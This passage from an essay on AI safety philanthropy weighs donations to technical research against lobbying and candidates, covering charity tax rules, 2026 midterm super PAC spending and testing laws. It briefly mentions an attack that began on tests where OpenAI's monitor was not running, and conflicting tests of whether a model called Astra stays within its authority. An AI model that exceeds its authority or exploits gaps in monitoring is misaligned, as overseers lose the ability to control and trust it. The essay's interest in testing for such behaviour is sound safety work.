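
| Activity | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) group |
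|---|---|---|
| Research and advice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Public advocacy | Allowed, but urging people to press for a particular bill counts as lobbying | Allowed |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the group's social purpose |
| Election spending | Forbidden | Allowed, if it isn't the group's main activity |

Charities can lobby more than many donors assume. A charity can choose a fixed scale that lets it spend a fifth of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A research charity with a budget of $17 million could spend the full $1 million, about three times the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) group, spent on lobbying in 2025.

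A private foundation, such as the one through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give, can support a 501(c)(4) group only for non-partisan work, and must follow burdensome rules for checking how the group spends the money. Most donor-advised funds (accounts from which people recommend gifts to charities) and company matching programmes exclude these groups.

An individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election in 2025–26, or $7,000 for a primary and general election together. *Coming around to political donations*, a forum post, concludes that a rich donor can give a candidate no more than a small donor can. A campaign that wants $1 million needs at least 143 people giving the maximum. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes well-paid AI company staff as one source of such donations. *Super PACs*, committees that buy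 their own election advertising, can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates.

Political gifts cost donors more because they aren't tax-deductible. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 forum post that argues for funding advocacy instead, works through the case of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity. The first 0.5% of income, $25,000, earns no deduction. The rest saves 35% in tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. A 501(c)(4) group would get only $658,750 for the same personal cost, so it would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. If the donor's employer matches charitable gifts one for one, the group would have to do about three times as much. Donors who give less than 0.5% of their income get no deduction either way, so they face no tax penalty for political gifts.

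If an AI company employee has to sell shares to make a political donation, it has to do even more good per dollar to match a charitable one. Campaign donations don't let people avoid capital gains tax, according to a reader's correction in Transformer. Suppose the same donor has $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing and would owe about 24% tax on selling them. The shares are worth $760,000 to her after tax. Giving them to a charity saves her $341,250 in income tax, so the gift costs her about $419,000. If she gives $419,000 to a super PAC instead, it has to do 2.4 times as much good per dollar as the charity to match that gift.

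Some people think political gifts easily pass that test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on politics, estimates that giving to politicians and political committees does roughly five times as much good as giving to the best 501(c)(4) groups. *Stop donating to AI safety research* reports this estimate without checking it, and the estimate dates from before the November elections.

### How much goes to policy now?

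The funders' totals don't separate research from policy, so estimates of the division are rough. Michael Dickens, who spent three months reviewing the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, gives what he calls a quick estimate that advocacy, drafting and communication get less than 10% as much money as research, including policy research. If that applies to the roughly $500 million that philanthropists gave in 2025, those three activities together got about $45 million at most. Dickens also cites a count of LinkedIn profiles that found three AI governance researchers for every advocate.

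*Stop donating to AI safety research* makes the imbalance look even larger. It reports that only three of the 158 grants on one of Coefficient Giving's lists for 2025 were for policy work. A commenter replied that Coefficient had made several other policy grants of over $1 million, including to the think tanks GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The author admitted to searching the list for the word "policy". But the larger grants the commenter named all went to charities, which can't do much lobbying. The only notable Coefficient grant to a 501(c)(4) group that the author found was $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

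The same post contrasts more than $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's $310,000. That ratio of over 300 to one is misleading, because it compares a whole industry with a single group, and because the larger figure covers all federal lobbying by eleven big technology companies, which also lobby about taxes, competition and much else. OpenAI spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the Action Fund, and Nvidia spent $4.95 million. The industry has far more lobbyists, but a donor could match OpenAI's lobbying budget for less than a tenth of the Redwood grant.

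Small advocacy groups seem short of money. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* describes the Action Fund, the AI Policy Network, PauseAI US and several others as looking for funding, but that is weak evidence because most nonprofits are. Better evidence comes from a British commenter with five or six years of lobbying experience and good government contacts, who had seen only one or two suitable jobs in the field in the past six to twelve months. This is one case of an experienced person waiting for a job, whereas in research a shortage of experienced people often delays spending.

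The legal form of these groups may affect their fundraising less than the work they do. Another commenter said that charities such as Palisade and PauseAI also struggle to raise money for advocacy, because most large funders dislike that work. If so, donors who want to keep their tax deduction can still find neglected policy work to fund.

But these groups couldn't use much money. At its 2025 rate, the Action Fund would take 32 years to spend $10 million on lobbying. A few tens of millions of dollars a year could change this part of the field completely, but a foundation with $1 billion to give could put only a small part of it there.

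### Why policy might be the better buy

AI companies can ignore safety findings that slow them down. A company that adopts a costly precaution may lose customers to competitors that don't. A law that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. *Stop donating to AI safety research* concludes that safety advances stay optional without legislation, and that lobbying therefore does more good than further research.

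This goes too far, since companies have adopted monitoring and delayed a release without a law requiring it. But those companies chose to act and could afford to, and OpenAI's monitor wasn't running on the tests where the July attack began. A legal requirement would be most valuable for precautions that are expensive, that customers can't see, and that are useless to a company unless its rivals take them too.

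The political record gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism about passing such laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Dickens takes the near miss as a sign that success is achievable. *Stop donating to AI safety research* attributes the veto to industry lobbying. It also blames Nvidia for the defeat of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain countries. The Senate passed that act as part of a defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped it. Nobody knows whether a few million dollars more from safety groups would have changed either outcome.

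MIRI now puts policy ahead of technical research, as advocates of policy work recommend. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, and its 2024 strategy update made policy and communications its top priority. MIRI then ran its first fundraiser in six years, aiming for $6 million. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, which secured all of a further $1.6 million in matching funds. Partly because of money, MIRI went into 2026 not knowing whether it could hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more.

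MIRI's shift from alignment research to policy deserves some attention, because the organisation had good reason to keep believing in its own speciality. But MIRI changed course because it doubts that alignment research can succeed in time, which isn't evidence that lobbying works. Donors who are more hopeful about research have less reason to follow MIRI, and those who share its pessimism still need to ask whether governments would agree to a halt.

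Timing also favours policy. Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), and the new Congress will sit for two years of a three-year deadline. New members choose staff and decide which bills to sponsor early in their terms, so a group that starts lobbying in 2028 will have missed most of these decisions. An amendment is useless after the vote. Research also loses value with delay, but a test that is six months late is usually still useful.

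Candidates and some partisan groups need small donors because they can't take certain kinds of institutional money, as Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten in September. A gift to such a candidate doesn't replace one that Coefficient would have made, so fungibility is much less of a problem. But he had no good list of whom to support, and the federal elections are now two years away. For now, most of the useful political work is drafting, advice and lobbying.

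### What the midterm money bought

The best evidence on political spending comes from the 2026 elections, when two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The table's figures are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

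| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First (85% against 59%), partly because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won without its support. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), only 5% of the two networks' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general elections. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising may do more to introduce a candidate.

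The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, was running for Congress. Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival, but Bores lost. Voters had many other reasons to choose someone else, so the loss doesn't prove that the money was useless. But the $15 million that failed to win this one seat out of 435 in the House would have paid for 500 projects at the average grantmaking.ai grant.

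Leading the Future's victory was also expensive. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after heavy protests from OpenAI's staff. That donation was about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, later left too.

Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost, though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points. Most of the other Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

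The wider technology industry did no better. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of twelve competitive races with known results. They spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners. Much of this was crypto money, and Democrats did well generally, so the results show that money couldn't overcome a strong national swing, not that it never matters in a close race.

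Groups that favour regulation did help elect some allies to Congress. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won with Public First's help. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Another group, the Guardrails Alliance, spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who unseated a California congressman. It also spent money attacking him.

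A candidate who wins with a donor's help may still oppose the donor's policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Safety donors can expect some of the candidates they support to disagree with them too.

Safety groups also have a harder task than their opponents, who can stop a federal bill at any of three stages. The bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If it had an independent 60% chance at each stage, it would have about a 22% chance of becoming law. Industry money that helps block the bill at one stage can undo what safety groups paid for at the other two.

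### How political spending can backfire

Leicht argues that too much money from too few visible groups makes opponents organise and could turn AI safety into a partisan cause. He says heavy industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. Spending by safety groups could easily have the same effect.

His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of almost 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in June 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given more money and authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan.

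Leicht liked the draft and admits that this biases him. He thinks it would probably have failed anyway, but he worries that other politicians who care about safety but disagree with the coalition on something else will now keep quiet. The groups that opposed the draft were betting that public concern would grow and a better offer would follow. NBC's exit poll gives them some support, since it found that two-thirds of voters expect AI to do more harm than good. But if the important years are 2027 to 2029, even a much better law in 2029 may come too late.

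Whether to accept a weak law depends partly on whether weak laws tend to lead to stronger ones or prevent them. Dickens briefly reviewed historical examples and found cases of both, but his impression was that weak regulation more often leads to stronger regulation. This evidence may not apply to a federal law that overrides stronger state laws, because such a law would remove protections as well as add them.

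Donors can also damage the candidates they support. *Stop donating to AI safety research* suggests that Sam Bankman-Fried's backing almost certainly hurt Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost. Keeping donors secret carries a different risk. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group linked to the Public First super PACs, lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue but won't comment on its own donors. Opponents who suspect that AI money is buying AI policy can easily use this against the group.

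Some funders have tried to avoid this suspicion. Manifund reports that when Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it now normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants might affect. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their staff. Anthropic has given Public First Action $20 million, which the group can't use on elections. Even so, critics will find it harder to dismiss a group's views as a company's when its funding comes from a donor without AI wealth.

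Dickens accepts that advocacy can backfire but thinks campaigners have to take the risk at some point, since governments seldom pass laws that nobody asks for. His research found that peaceful protests increased public support, although he has no direct evidence about other kinds of advocacy. He also thinks past campaigns did harm by telling people how important AI would be, which encouraged some of them to build it. Policy work can therefore speed up AI just as research can.

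The results of policy work are at least as hard to measure as those of technical research. A funder can read a research paper and ask other scientists to check it. When a lobbyist claims credit for a clause in a bill, dozens of other people may have asked for the same clause, and the legislator has reasons to thank all of them, whether or not they made a difference.

### What a law needs from research

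Dickens suggests a rule that would make companies stop training larger systems when "warning sign X" occurs, until they adopt "mitigations Y/Z". Lawyers can draft most of that rule, but somebody has to find out what X, Y and Z are. If the warning sign is too sensitive, the rule stops harmless work and loses political support. Companies can also comply and still build a system that causes a catastrophe if the warning sign misses the dangerous cases.

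A law that requires an independent test of every powerful AI model before release needs tests that detect dangerous behaviour, a standard for passing them, and testers with enough skill and access to apply them. Tests of whether Astra stays within its authority gave conflicting results, which shows that the choice of tests matters. Under a law that named only OpenAI's own test, Astra would have been approved and the public would have been told it was safe.

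The law would also make research more useful, because companies would have to pass tests that they now ignore. It could give independent investigators the access that they now get only with a company's permission. It would also create steady demand for testers, which might persuade engineers to make a career of testing.

Technical research and policy work increase each other's value. Suppose the earlier $10 million research programme, which in its more hopeful version saves 120,000 lives in expectation, is meant to produce a test. Without a law, there is a 30% chance that the leading developers would adopt a useful test. Suppose also that a testing law would raise this to 80%, and that a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of passing the law by 2 percentage points. The campaign would then make the adoption of each test one percentage point more likely. For a single programme, this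 would save only 4,000 more lives in expectation, but the law would apply to every test the field has produced.

| Research programmes already funded | Expected lives saved by one more programme | Expected lives saved by the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| 30 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 60 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| Any number, once the law has passed | 320,000 | 0 |

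All these inputs are invented, and 2 percentage points for $10 million may be generous after the Bores race. If the campaign achieved only half as much, it would take 60 research programmes instead of 30 for the two to be equally good. The table also favours research by assuming that the next research programme is as good as the first, which is unlikely in a large field because of diminishing returns.

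### Dividing a budget

In the example, the benefit is proportional to the number of useful tests multiplied by the probability that companies use them. The next dollar therefore does more good where it produces the larger *percentage* increase in one of these two factors. With 30 programmes already funded, one more increases the expected number of useful tests by about 3.3%. The campaign raises the probability of adoption from 30% to 31%, which is also an increase of about 3.3%.

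The main argument for funding neglected policy work is that a gift of $1 million would more than quadruple the Action Fund's 2025 lobbying, but would add little to a research field that gets hundreds of millions a year. However, four times as much lobbying doesn't make a law four times as likely. The comparison depends on the percentage change in the chance that companies use the tests, which nobody has measured for lobbying on AI.

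A large foundation should fund both research and policy work, because each becomes less useful if the other lags behind. It can pay for most of the research, policy advice and public education, while individuals support the lobbying and candidates that it can't. A small donor doesn't need to split a gift between the two. If advocacy still gets less than a tenth as much money as research, a donor who thinks a law requiring testing has a realistic chance has good reason to give everything to a competent lobbying group. If the donor would lose a tax deduction by doing so, the group should be able to do at least 1.5 times as much good per dollar to make up for it. A donor who thinks such a law is hopeless before 2030 should pay for tests that companies might adopt voluntarily.

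The order of spending also matters, because a newcomer needs 12 to 18 months to become useful. If a funder waits for Congress to pass the law before training testers, there will be too few of them for the law's first year or more. During that time the government could delay releases until testers were available, which would anger the companies, or let the companies test themselves. Some laws allow more time. Dickens notes that the rules in California's SB 53, which resemble his proposal to make companies' published safety policies binding, don't fully take effect until 2030. But a law with such a long delay would do little for a donor who expects the decisive systems in 2029.
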